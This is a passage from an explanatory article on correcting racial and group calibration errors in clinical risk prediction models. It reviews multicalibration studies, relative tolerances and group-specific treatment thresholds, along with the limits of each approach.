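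Improvements are smaller with less data. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* tested multicalibration in two Boston emergency departments, on 160,016 and 22,222 visits. The average calibration error across combinations of race, ethnicity and gender fell from 8.3 to 6.5 percentage points in the first and from 11.1 to 8.0 in the second. The algorithm's tolerance was 1 point, so most of the correction did not carry over to new patients or did not reach the smallest groups. Random error in small groups probably also inflates these figures.

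The label in both departments was the doctor's decision to admit. Multicalibration made the predictions match those decisions more closely, so any racial bias in past admissions became part of the corrected scores.

*Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, June 2025) tested whether corrections still work when the patient population changes. It used a weaker method that corrects each group's average error but not its errors at every level of risk. The corrected models were then applied to patients from other places and periods, and to populations changed by migration. On average, the correction still reduced the mean calibration error across groups by 71.8% and its variance by 70.7%. This is encouraging, although the groups it names are based on age, gender and socioeconomic status, not race.

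Multicalibration is often unnecessary. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine data sets. For simple neural networks trained on tabular data, the type of data most like clinical risk factors, multicalibration did not reduce the error in the worst-calibrated group. Recalibrating everyone together sometimes worked nearly as well as multicalibration. But the researchers defined most groups by features in the data, such as race and age, which the models could generally learn from, so the results are weaker evidence about models that omit race.

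They also found that the algorithms overfit easily and need careful tuning. In theory, halving the tolerance of the original algorithm requires about 16 times as many patients. Data are scarce partly because developers usually correct a model with a small sample held out from training. *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) proposes requiring calibration in each group during training, which uses the whole data set.

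The tolerance can be too generous for patients at low risk. In La Cava and colleagues' example, a tolerance of 5 points allows a relative error of about 6% at a predicted risk of 90%, but 20% at a predicted risk of 30%. The problem is worse for screening. With a tolerance of 1 point, someone with a predicted lung cancer risk of 1.5% could have a real risk of 2.5%, well above the 2% threshold for a scan. The ten-point bands in their experiments would also group together everyone with a predicted risk from 0% to 10%.

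La Cava and colleagues therefore set the tolerance as a percentage of each group's event rate. In their emergency admission models, this reduced the largest relative errors by 40% to 79% with almost no change in AUC. This method requires even more data, because a small percentage of a low event rate is a very small tolerance.

### Changing the threshold instead

A hospital can also leave the predictions alone and change the score at which it acts for each group. In their 2022 study of heart disease models, Pfohl and colleagues explain how to find that score from a group's calibration curve. If the intervention is worthwhile at a real risk of 7.5%, the hospital acts at the score where the group's observed risk reaches 7.5%. With the recalibration equations above, that score is 10.6% for A and 4.4% for B.

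Using a separate risk-score threshold for each group leads to the same decisions as group recalibration and also requires each patient's race. The two thresholds correspond to the same real risk, unlike thresholds chosen to select the same share of each group, though they can look like a double standard.

This method does not require the hospital to change a company's software or the scores that other departments use. But the displayed risks remain wrong. A member of B would hear that their risk is 4.8% when it is 8%, which matters if they want to weigh the treatment themselves.

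The method also fails if higher scores do not reliably mean higher risk, because then no single cutoff separates the patients who should be treated from those who should not. And it requires the hospital to record outcomes equally well in every group. If the records miss some of A's events, the observed curve for A is too low, and a threshold of 10.6% would exclude from treatment people whose real risk is well above 7.5%.
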